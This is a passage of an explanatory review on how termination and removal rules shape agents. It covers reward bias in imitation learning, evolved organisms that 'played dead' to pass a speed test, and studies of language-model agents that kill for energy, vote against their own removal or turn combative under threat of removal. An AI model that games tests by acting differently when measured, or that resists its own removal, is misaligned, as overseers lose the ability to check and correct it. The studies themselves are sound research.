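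Researchers often model the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave and where every reward is zero. This lets them use the same formulas for tasks that end and tasks that don't. Whether ending is better than continuing then depends on the rewards for continuing. With a discount factor of γ, receiving c per step forever is worth c/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and c = −1, that is −100, so ending is much better than continuing. For c = +1, continuing is worth 100, so ending is much worse.

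*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines this bias in agents that learn by imitating an expert. In the methods it studies, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert's recordings rather than from the agent, and the agent's reward depends on D. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it pushes the agent towards long episodes, while another, log D, is never positive and pushes it towards short ones. This bias is present before the agent has learned anything about the expert.

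Their smallest example has three states: a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert walks straight through. A second route goes back from the midpoint to the start once before finishing. With the first formula, a fully trained discriminator pays 0.301 for moving to the midpoint, 0.477 for moving to the goal, and nothing for going back, since the expert never did that. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

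- Direct route: 0.301 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.773
- Route with the detour: 0.301 + 0 + 0.980 × 0.301 + 0.970 × 0.477 = 1.059

The detour earns more because it collects the payment for the first move twice, and the useless step back costs almost nothing.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5 for every action on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so the reward contained no information about the expert. The agent still scored about 1,000 per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score, and beat a network trained directly to copy the expert's actions. A constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay up. On two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

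Even when a reward formula allows both positive and negative values, Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This happens because the discriminator easily distinguishes an unskilled agent from the expert early in training, so most rewards are negative.

They stopped assuming that the ending is worth zero. The program adds the absorbing state to the recordings of both expert and agent, with an extra input to mark it, and the discriminator assigns it a reward like any other state. With this change, the agent quickly learned the robot-arm tasks. In the maze, a designer could make the same correction by hand. Under a penalty of 1 per step, an agent that falls into the pit would keep losing 1 per step until step 100, for a return of −100. Under a reward of 1 per step, an agent that reaches the goal would keep receiving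 1 per step, for a return of 20 + 10 + 80 = 110, more than it would get by stalling.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two errors "survival bias" and "termination bias", and argues that the remedy doesn't handle tasks with several endings. This objection seems fair, because Kostrikov's program uses one absorbing state for all endings, so the same learned reward would follow both the pit and the goal. A designer with a maze like the one above would need to distinguish the two.

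### Why a time limit is not a death

Episodes also stop because the designer wants to start a new one. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that recording such a stop as a death teaches the agent something false. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate V(s) of the return an agent can still expect from state s. After each step, they move the estimate for the state the agent has just left towards a target:

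- r, if the agent died
- r + γV(s′), if it went on to a new state s′

Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and could continue indefinitely, so that every state is worth 100 when γ = 0.99. In the middle of an episode, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the program treats the time limit as a death, the target for the last step is only 1. The agent may be in the same state both times, so its value estimate settles somewhere between 1 and 100.

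The correction for a time limit depends on why the limit exists. If it only serves to give the agent varied experience, the program should keep the term γV(s′) when time runs out. Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Discriminator Soft Actor Critic without Extrinsic Rewards* (2020) combines this approach with Kostrikov's method by adding an absorbing state only when something other than a time limit ended the episode.

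If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs the remaining time as an input. In one of Pardo's examples, waiting earns nothing and jumping earns a reward of 1, but the agent loses 1 on every step after the jump. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Without the remaining time as an input, the agent can do no better than never jumping.

Knowing how much time is left changes how much risk an agent should take. In another of their examples, a car is in a slow queue. Staying in line has a 50% chance of moving it forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward and a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. Suppose the car is one place from the exit and gets nothing unless it arrives. With one step left, it should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time rather than 50%. With two steps left, it should stay in line first and overtake only if that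 fails, which succeeds 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% of the time. Overtaking at once, and again if the car neither advances nor crashes, succeeds 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 88% of the time. The best choice changes because a crash on the first of two steps also takes away the second attempt.

Pardo and colleagues trained an agent to move Hopper, a simulated robot, for 300 steps, with the time as one of its inputs. The agent learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, which they call a "photo finish". The robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. This is specification gaming if the designer wanted a robot that can hop, but not if the designer wanted the greatest distance in 300 steps. An agent trained without the time input and with no discounting instead learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for being alive, much like the stalling agent in the maze.

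Announcing the end also gives agents that share a resource less reason to conserve it. GovSim's fishers had reason to leave 50 tons in the lake because the stock would double by the next month. If they know that the twelfth month is the last, the 50 tons they leave are worth nothing to them, so each does better by catching more. A designer who wants to study conservation may therefore prefer to hide the final month or choose it at random.

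### Credit for an agent that has died

An agent in a team may do something useful that kills it. If the team wins 30 steps later, the agent's history has already ended, so a learning algorithm that uses only this history gives the sacrifice no credit for the win. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) named this the posthumous credit assignment problem.

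The game Dungeon Escape has five agents, a locked door and a green dragon that carries the key. An agent that runs into the dragon kills it and dies as well. The key drops, and a surviving agent has to take it to the door before a pink dragon catches that agent. The whole group receives a reward of 1 if anyone gets out.

The usual solution is to move each dead agent into an absorbing state, where it stays until the group has finished, so that the reward can still be credited to the agent's last action. Cohen and colleagues object that the program must then store and process entries for agents that no longer do anything, and reserve room for the largest possible number of agents. The network also has to learn which inputs to ignore. To isolate this last problem, they trained networks to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with zeros in place of any missing numbers. The more zeros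 there could be, the longer an ordinary network took to learn.

In their own method, MA-POCA, a shared network called the critic estimates the group's future return during training, using only the observations of living agents. The critic uses attention, which can take in any number of inputs, so when an agent dies, the critic can still estimate the survivors' return. This estimate becomes part of the target for the dead agent's last action. If the survivors are certain to escape 30 steps later and γ = 0.99, the sacrifice is worth 0.99³⁰ = 0.74 of the reward, although the agent that made it will never observe that reward.

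The method then works out how much of this the agent contributed. A second network estimates the group's return from every agent's observations and the other agents' actions, but not the agent's own action, and the program subtracts this estimate from the target. Suppose an agent next to the dragon attacks it half the time, and the group escapes only if the agent attacks. The estimate is then 0.37, so attacking scores +0.37 and holding back scores −0.37. As with the difference reward, the subtraction doesn't change which action is best for the group.

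The researchers compared MA-POCA with COMA, an established method to which they added absorbing states, and with PPO, in which each agent learns only from its own experience. They ran each method ten times on four games. In the two games where agents can die or appear during an episode, MA-POCA learned much faster than COMA and varied less between runs. COMA eventually reached the best policy, but PPO never did. In Dungeon Escape, the PPO agents could use a key when they saw one, but they escaped only about half the time, when one of them accidentally bumped into the green dragon. Their score fell during training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon.

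Three of the four games came from the researchers' own toolkit, and they wrote new ones because existing games lacked these features. The clearest result is that dead agents slow learning in a network with absorbing states. PPO's failure is less surprising, since its agents could not learn from anything that happened after they died.

In Baton Pass, another of these games, Cohen and colleagues deliberately gave agents an incentive to leave. Each agent collects an orb and presses a button that creates the next agent, after which it can do nothing useful and may block the way. At every step, the group loses 0.000125 reward for each agent that exists. An agent can disappear by touching an exit, which itself brings no reward or penalty. Leaving is worthwhile because it stops the per-step penalty for that agent, the same reason the agent in the maze jumped into the pit.

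### Taking a rival out of the game

A termination rule can also give agents a reason to end one another. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues studied this in a game called Gathering (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017). Two players collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

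The researchers varied the delay before apples grew back and the length of the removal, and trained the players for 40 million steps. They measured aggression as how often players fired while both were in the game. Players became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. When the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

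A rough calculation shows why both settings matter. Suppose a player can pick up at most one apple every two steps, and an attack takes ten steps of aiming and firing.

| Apples that grow back per step | Length of removal | Apples gained from the rival's absence | Apples missed during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 steps | 5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 5 steps | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 25 steps | 0 | 5 |

In the first two rows, the players normally share 0.4 apples per step, so each gets 0.2, while a player left alone gets 0.4. Only the long removal gains the attacker more than it loses by attacking. In the last row, each player already collects as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains it nothing. The example leaves out the chance that the rival fires first, which gives even a peaceful player a reason to attack.

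Firing is an imperfect measure of aggression, because a player loses only time by firing and may fire without targeting anyone. But Leibo and colleagues also played aggressive and peaceful policies against each other and report that the resulting payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma.

Removal has different effects in later games. In HarvestPatch, used in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), apples grow back depending on how many unpicked ones remain nearby, and a hit removes a player for 50 steps. Removing a player reduces the pressure on the apples, so it can help the group as well as the attacker. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses Gathering, with removals of 25 steps, alongside a game called Cleanup, in which the attacker loses 1 reward for a hit and the target loses 50 and is removed for 25 steps. Even a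 target that would have picked an apple on every step loses only 25 reward from being removed, so the penalty matters more than the removal in Cleanup.

### Organisms that played dead

Evolved programs may have no reward. Suppose an agent has a probability b of producing one offspring and a probability d of dying in each step. On average, the number of such agents is then multiplied by 1 + b − d per step. A mutation that adds 0.01 to b spreads if it adds less than that to d, and is outcompeted if it adds more. Evolution therefore tends to produce agents that avoid whatever the designer's rules make them die of, including in ways the designer didn't foresee.

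*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes gathered through researchers' mailing lists, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria ran into this problem with programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to study how the programs cope with high mutation rates, so he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

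Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, whereas the inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They appeared dead, so the system let them through, and they then copied themselves quickly in the main environment.

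Ofria repaired the separate test by drawing its inputs at random, as in the main environment. This helped, but speeds still rose. Organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random, only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, so half of such mutants survived and could then copy faster in the main environment. Ofria finally dropped the separate test. He tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the main environment and removed any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

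A program that stopped on one particular input could pass the test without representing it as a test, and deletion removed the mutants that lacked this response. The first repair removed the signal that distinguished the two environments, but the test still relied on a single sample of each mutant's behaviour. The last repair measured the behaviour Ofria wanted to limit, and did so in the environment where it mattered. Since the case is an anecdote, it shows that evolution can defeat a test in this way, but not how often it does.

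### Sixty thousand agents without a reward

Neural networks can evolve under the same pressure. In Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), thousands of agents lived in one world for a million steps without a reset and died if their energy fell below a minimum. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) used larger populations, of more than 60,000 agents, on a grid of about a million cells. Its formal model is a stochastic game without reward functions, plus a record of which agents are alive and who their parents were.

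Each agent needs water, energy and biomass. Every action uses up some water and energy, and an agent that runs short loses health rapidly. Ageing also does slowly increasing damage, so no agent lives forever. An agent dies when its health reaches zero, and everything it carried drops onto the cell where it stood. An agent with enough resources can produce an offspring with a slightly mutated copy of its network. It has to give the offspring some of its own biomass, whereas births in the earlier simulation Polyworld took nothing from the parents.

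The rule about a dead agent's belongings had large effects, including extinctions and foraging trips that no rule specified. On a map with sea and a beach, agents kept wandering onto land, where they got lost and died of thirst. Each death moved biomass from the water to the beach. In one run on a 256 × 256 grid, almost all the biomass was on land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died around step 185,000. All four runs with these agents ended in extinction. When the researchers gave agents a compass, some evolved to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water, and all four populations survived.

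In another set of runs, on a map covered by ocean, agents could attack. One attack kills every agent in the 3 × 3 square in front of the attacker, which can then eat what the victims drop. Bejjani and colleagues compared agents that could see nearby cells with agents that could not. The table averages four runs for each combination.

| Grid | Attacks as a share of actions, with vision | Kills per attack, with vision | Attacks as a share of actions, without vision | Kills per attack, without vision |
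|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 1.5% | 0.73 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | 1.5% | 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | 1.4% | 0.76 | 2.1% | 0.69 |

On the larger grids, agents with vision attacked less often, but their attacks were far more likely to kill, which fits the researchers' description of predation. This advantage in kills per attack nearly disappears on the 256 × 256 grid. The designers had provided the attack action, so only its use evolved. Agents without vision sometimes crowded together, where an attack in almost any direction kills somebody, so a high kill rate doesn't prove that an agent is hunting. The figures also don't include how much of its victims an attacker ate. Some of the killing may have served to remove competitors, as in Gathering.

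The researchers then weakened the attack on the 256 × 256 grid, which at full strength does 10 points of damage, an agent's maximum health. When they halved the damage, agents attacked less often and killed fewer agents per attack, while the population grew and agents spent more time eating. Halving it again made little difference. Leibo's players likewise attacked less when a successful attack removed a rival for less time. Leibo's players learned from rewards and the grid's agents evolved without any, but in both cases the designer could reduce violence by making attacks less effective, without prohibiting them.

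Most of these experiments had only four runs per condition. Repeating a run with the same random seed can also give a different history, because of small differences in how graphics processors round numbers. The contrast between agents with and without a compass is better supported, because Bejjani and colleagues checked it in another 192 runs. In those runs, a compass cut the extinction rate to about 3% of the rate without one.

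## Language-model agents that are told they can die

Rewards and selection can both produce agents that avoid death, but neither acts on a language-model agent that doesn't learn during a run. Such an agent gets the termination rule from its prompt, so its response depends on how the model interprets words such as "die".

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested this in a simulated world where agents die when they run out of energy. The agents had no stated goal, but some killed others for their energy or turned back from a dangerous task. Masumori and Ikegami concluded that language models pick up a survival instinct from the human writing they train on. The August 2025 preprint doesn't seem to have been revised, and Masumori still cited the original version in June 2026.

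### What the agents read

The world follows Sugarscape, a 1996 model in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. The grid here has 30 × 30 cells, and the program enforces these rules:

- Moving one cell costs 2 energy. Staying put or sending a message costs 1.
- An agent that steps onto an energy source gains 50 energy and uses up the source. New sources appear over time.
- An agent can give energy to a nearby agent, or kill it and take its energy.
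- Reproducing costs 150 energy and is possible only while fewer than 60 agents are alive.
- An agent dies when its energy drops below zero, and the program removes it.

At each step, the model receives its energy level, the positions of nearby objects, any messages, and its own notes from the last three steps. It replies with its thoughts, an action, a message of up to 250 characters, and a new note of up to 1,000 characters.

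Masumori and Ikegami call the agents' behaviour spontaneous because the prompt sets no survival goal, but the prompt contains many hints that a model could easily take as the opening of a survival story. Agents read that without energy "you die and are removed from the world", and that they can "attack and kill" others. Their status report lists their descendants, their attackers and their age in "steps survived". At every step, the researchers also ask them to describe their "thoughts and feelings".

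The researchers tried replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". They report comparable behaviour but give no numbers, and they don't mention any test without "you die".

Some of the other evidence for an instinct is weak. With attacking and sharing switched off, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps, which Masumori and Ikegami read as a sign of "intrinsic reproductive drives". But "reproduce" was one of six moves listed for the agents, and agents that occasionally chose it when they had enough energy would produce the same kind of growth.

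They also point to Taylor's law, a pattern in animal populations where the variance of a quantity grows as a power of its mean. The power was 1.80 for the energy at which agents reproduced. But a power near 2 needs no biological explanation, because the power is 2 whenever the standard deviation is proportional to the mean. For example, if the mean doubles from 200 to 400 energy and the standard deviation doubles from 40 to 80, the variance quadruples from 1,600 to 6,400.

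The models behaved differently from one another in 1,000-step runs with all actions available and the cap of 60 agents in force. GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. GPT-4.1-mini rarely shared and kept trying to reproduce. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, and shared less when it attacked more. Energy sources kept reappearing in these runs, so not every attack was a last resort.

### Two agents without food

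Masumori and Ikegami tested this more directly by placing two agents next to each other with 20 energy each and no energy sources anywhere. An agent that moves at every step starves after about ten moves, or about 20 if it kills its partner immediately. It starves either way, but it sees only nearby cells and can't know that the whole grid is empty. Killing therefore doubles how far the survivor can search, although two living agents that search in different directions can cover as much ground together.

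The researchers ran the test with the default prompt and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." The table shows their percentages as numbers of trials out of six.

| Model | Attacked, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, default | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
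| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the default prompt, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared in 83.3%. One agent announced its attack to the victim: "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." Another wrote that its partner had already attacked it, although an attack should have been fatal. Either attacks sometimes failed or the model made this one up.

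The results imply six trials, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth and the standard deviations fit that number. For instance, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 2.83 acts of sharing per trial in the game condition, with a standard deviation of 6.94, which matches one trial with 17 acts of sharing and five with none.

Six trials are too few to establish the effect of the game sentence. GPT-4o's attacks fell from five trials in six (83.3%) to one in six (16.7%). Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gives a two-sided p of about 0.08. Across all eight models, attacks fell from 11 trials in 48 to 4 in 48, for a p of about 0.09. Twice as many GPT-4o trials with the same attack rates would have given a p of 0.003, so a modest extension of the experiment might have shown whether the sentence has an effect.

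Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt called the simulation a game because its aggression otherwise reflects a genuine survival instinct. Calling it a game may instead have changed which character the model played. Their text describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as peaceful only under the default prompt, but in their table it attacked in half of the default trials and in none of the game trials.

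The differences between models are better supported. Five attacks in six trials against none in six gives a p-value of about 0.015, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses the most aggressive of eight models. The claim that larger models are more aggressive doesn't fit the table. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the default prompt.

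### The treasure behind the poison

The same researchers also instructed single agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, the route crossed a poison area, and agents were told that anyone who stepped on poison "will die soon". In the control version, the route was safe. The table gives the number of trials out of six in which the agent complied.

| Model | Safe route | Poison |
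|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |

The drop in compliance from 100% to 33% reported in the abstract occurred in three of the eight models, with a p-value of about 0.06 for each. Across all eight models, compliance fell from 45 of 48 trials to 31 of 48. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand times, so the poison evidently deterred some agents.

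GPT-4o-mini adds little evidence for this result because it probably had trouble with the task itself. It complied in only half of the safe trials and made 9.3 hesitant moves per trial on the safe route, nearly as many as the 11.3 it made near the poison. Three of the larger models complied every time despite the poison.

It is also unclear whether complying helped the agents get the treasure. The three models that always complied advanced about 6.7 cells north on the poison route, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe one. Masumori and Ikegami don't explain the difference. If the agents died on the way, they never got the treasure, and turning back was the better choice.

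A single survival instinct should make a model more likely to kill for energy and less likely to walk into poison. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials and always crossed the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy to a starving partner and usually avoided the poison. Masumori and Ikegami respond that models express the instinct differently, through self-preservation, reproduction or the welfare of the group. This makes the claim hard to test, because killing a rival and feeding one would both count as evidence.

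### Drive, role-play or sensible play

At least three explanations fit these results. Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that the models learned a drive to survive. On their account, people's writing about decisions is full of reasoning about survival, and a model that learns to predict this writing adopts the same priorities.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) offers some support from a different setting. In its case study, a company's AI agent is threatened with dismissal if the company keeps losing money, and it misbehaves under this threat but not under normal conditions. The study links such misbehaviour to a "persona vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a self-preserving character. However, a model that was only playing such a character would also need to represent it internally.

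The second possibility is role-play. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, while prompts that constrained the model's role reduced it in most of them. The paper interprets this language as an imitation of how people talk about survival. On this view, an agent that reads about dying, killing and descendants continues the story as such stories usually go. Role-play and a learned drive may both come from the same training text, but only behaviour that comes from a learned drive should persist when the cues change.

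Agents may also be responding sensibly to the rules. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behaviour which looks like self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing a goal, with no "inner will to continue existing". Masumori and Ikegami's agents had no goal in the two-agent test, but they were asked in the prompt what they wanted to do next, and they could do almost nothing without staying alive.

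A designer could test for role-play by keeping the rules and changing the wording. The prompt could state that an agent with negative energy "leaves the grid" and that one agent can "transfer all energy from" another. If attacks became much rarer, the wording would be the likely cause. The designer could also distinguish a survival drive from sensible play by setting a goal that requires an agent to die, such as giving all its energy to a partner. An agent that plays sensibly would give up all its energy, while one with a strong survival drive would hold some back.

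Another approach is to change whose survival is at stake. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a model with performance figures for an AI system in use and a possible replacement. The model judges the same figures once as the system in use, once as the replacement, and once as a neutral arbiter. Its role does not affect which system performs better, so a judgement that changes with the role reveals a bias.

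Any of these tests would need far more than six trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in attacks from 50% to 30%, a researcher would need about 90 trials per condition.

### Votes on who must leave

No one appears to have directly replicated the Sugarscape-style study with models from 2026. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar grid in which agents die when they run out of food, and its prompt gives no advice on strategy, but its agents run on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

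*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest test on newer models. It extends the GovSim fishery described earlier. Agents can write laws as computer code and vote on them, including laws that remove a member. Each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round. In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units, enough for only four agents.

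To study the effect of wording, Rehm kept one law fixed. It removed a single named agent, and the voters were eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The only change to the prompt was a short note at the end. Each combination of note, food supply and victim received 80 votes. When the law named the voter itself, the results were:

| Note in the prompt | Food supply | Votes for the voter's own removal |
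|---|---|---|
| None | Plentiful | 4% |
| None | Just enough for five | 8% |
| None | Too little for five | 34% |
| Duty to the community | Too little for five | 91% |
| Act in your own interest | Too little for five | 2.5% |

With 80 votes per row, chance can't explain a gap between 91% and 2.5%. The two experiments don't test quite the same thing, because these notes tell agents what to care about, whereas the game sentence only changed the setting. But Rehm's result shows that any default preference for survival in these models is weak enough for one sentence to override. The 34% also suggests that agents respond to whether their sacrifice would help, since far fewer accepted removal when food was plentiful.

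Agents still favoured themselves over others. In the running simulation, each agent voted on its own law after a test run had shown whom the law would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own law 85% of the time when the law would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency.

Rehm also had agents vote on a law that would remove one of them, but only in a later round. When the ballot didn't identify the victim, agents approved their own removal about as often as another agent's. Naming the victim cut approval by 38.6 percentage points if it was the voter and by 5.5 points if it was another agent. This makes it unlikely that agents were simply choosing what was best for the group, because the group loses one member either way. The result could reflect either a learned drive to avoid removal or a model playing a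 villager who wants to stay.

Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive lowered support for removing another agent by 10 points, while telling them that removal required evidence and a prior warning lowered it by 28. The word "die" may therefore affect these newer models less than it seems to in the Sugarscape prompt, at least when another agent is at risk. Rehm got these figures by replaying votes on just two laws outside a running simulation, leaving out authors' votes on their own laws.

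### When staying active costs energy or money

In other simulations, the designer tells agents to survive. The five agents of Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, are small language models that pay energy for every token, or piece of text, they generate. The cost of a call is

C = 0.015 × T × √S

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A reply of 2,000 tokens costs a model of size 4 60 energy and one of size 9 90 energy. Agents earn 200, 500 or 800 energy for answering easy, medium or hard questions correctly. An agent with no energy left becomes inactive until another agent donates some.

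The prompt gives staying active as the agents' main motivation. One version adds the goal of maximising their own energy, and another adds maximising the group's total. With the group goal, agents donated energy to revive others, and some gave so much that they became inactive themselves. When Hansen and colleagues added a way to sabotage others that took little energy, agents rarely used it. A donation can reverse inactivity, unlike death in Sugarscape, so these agents may have taken more risks than they would have if inactivity were permanent.

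Death also works differently in other simulations. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) lists several worlds with mortal language-model agents, including one where an agent that loses its health cannot act until it is revived. In Emergence World, agents could die or remove themselves.

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) later gave six language-model agents real budgets in *OpenLife* and ran them on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each model call cost money, and an agent that spent its whole budget would stop running. None earned enough to support itself, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first independent income was $5, from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays.

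The software originally included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed it in late April and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the agents' own tendencies from that of the new prompt, particularly since they changed other parts of the system during the run.

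No agent was seen trying to seize resources or escape human control, though people monitored the agents and could stop them at any time. Even if the models have a survival drive, they were not good at surviving. They solved assigned problems well but were much worse at finding the problems they needed to solve to keep themselves going.

### Debates with a threat of removal

A designer can also threaten agents with removal to make them try harder. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Hunger Game Debate*, where language models discussed a question over several rounds. Each agent's prompt described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and stated that the loser would "receive no benefits" and "be removed from the platform". It also stated that completing the task was the agent's first priority.

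The main group was Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. Another language model rated their contributions for flattery, inflammatory language, boasting and attacks on others, which together made up an over-competition score. The researchers compared ordinary debates with debates under threat, and then added a judge that gave neutral feedback after every round.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | With the threat | Threat and fair judge |
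|---|---|---|---|
| Factual search: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Factual search: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The threat made agents more combative and their answers worse on all three tasks. The effect was much larger on the open-ended tasks, where no correct answer could settle the argument. The judge reduced the combative behaviour, but accuracy on the factual task fell to half its level under the threat alone. Ma and colleagues suspect that feedback made the agents agree too early and discouraged the guesses needed in a difficult search.

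In another version, the agents themselves voted on which proposal was worst. This also made the debate less combative, but as the rounds went on and agents dropped out, the votes became more aggressive and agents increasingly gave rivals bad reviews to protect themselves.

These results don't show that the agents feared removal, because the prompt introduced the threat together with a rule that only one agent could win. That rule alone gives an agent reason to boast and attack its rivals. Isolating the threat's effect would have required debates with a single winner in which the losers stayed. *Agent Island* (2026), a game modelled on the television show *Survivor* in which language models vote each other out, also combines removal with a single winner. The paper warns that how models act in this low-stakes game may not show how they would act when more depends on the outcome.

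Ma and colleagues also questioned the agents after each debate. They told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, whatever the actual result, and reminded it that the loser would be removed. When told they had lost, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4 accepted the punishment every time, and Claude Opus 4 did so 98.2% of the time, although the agents could have named a worse participant instead. Their answers had no consequences, so this is weak evidence that the models compete because the rules of the debate call for it rather than because they are determined to survive.

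## Gaps in the physics and the bookkeeping of a shared world

Even when the rewards and end conditions are sensible, gaps in the code that moves objects and does the bookkeeping can let an agent reach the stated goal in a way the designer thought was impossible.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena. Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes, and walls whose positions change from game to game. Agents can push themselves along the floor, turn, grab an object or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

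A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot act and nobody scores. On each later step, the hiders earn 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers earn the opposite. Agents earn nothing for using a box or a ramp.

The two sides trained against each other, and each successful strategy eventually met with an answer.

| Strategy | Side | Games played by then |
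|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | both | early in training |
| Building shelters from boxes | hiders | 25 million |
| Climbing in over a ramp | seekers | 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | hiders | 110 million |
| Riding on boxes | seekers | 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes first | hiders | 458 million |

These figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* and the others from the paper. Baker and colleagues report that their default model needed 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training, to reach the ramp defence.

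The researchers had expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, since it seemed to leave the seekers without a tool. About 270 million games later, seekers dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Anyone who stopped watching after 220 million games, twice as many as the ramp defence took, would have missed it. The variety of arenas also affected how many stages the agents reached. When the researchers removed the walls, the agents reached only four of the six stages, and with one agent on each side, only two.

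### What the simulator allowed

An agent moves by applying a force to itself, even when it isn't touching the floor. Grabbing an object ties it to the agent, so an agent on top of a box could grab the box and push itself, and both would move. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because people move by pushing against the ground.

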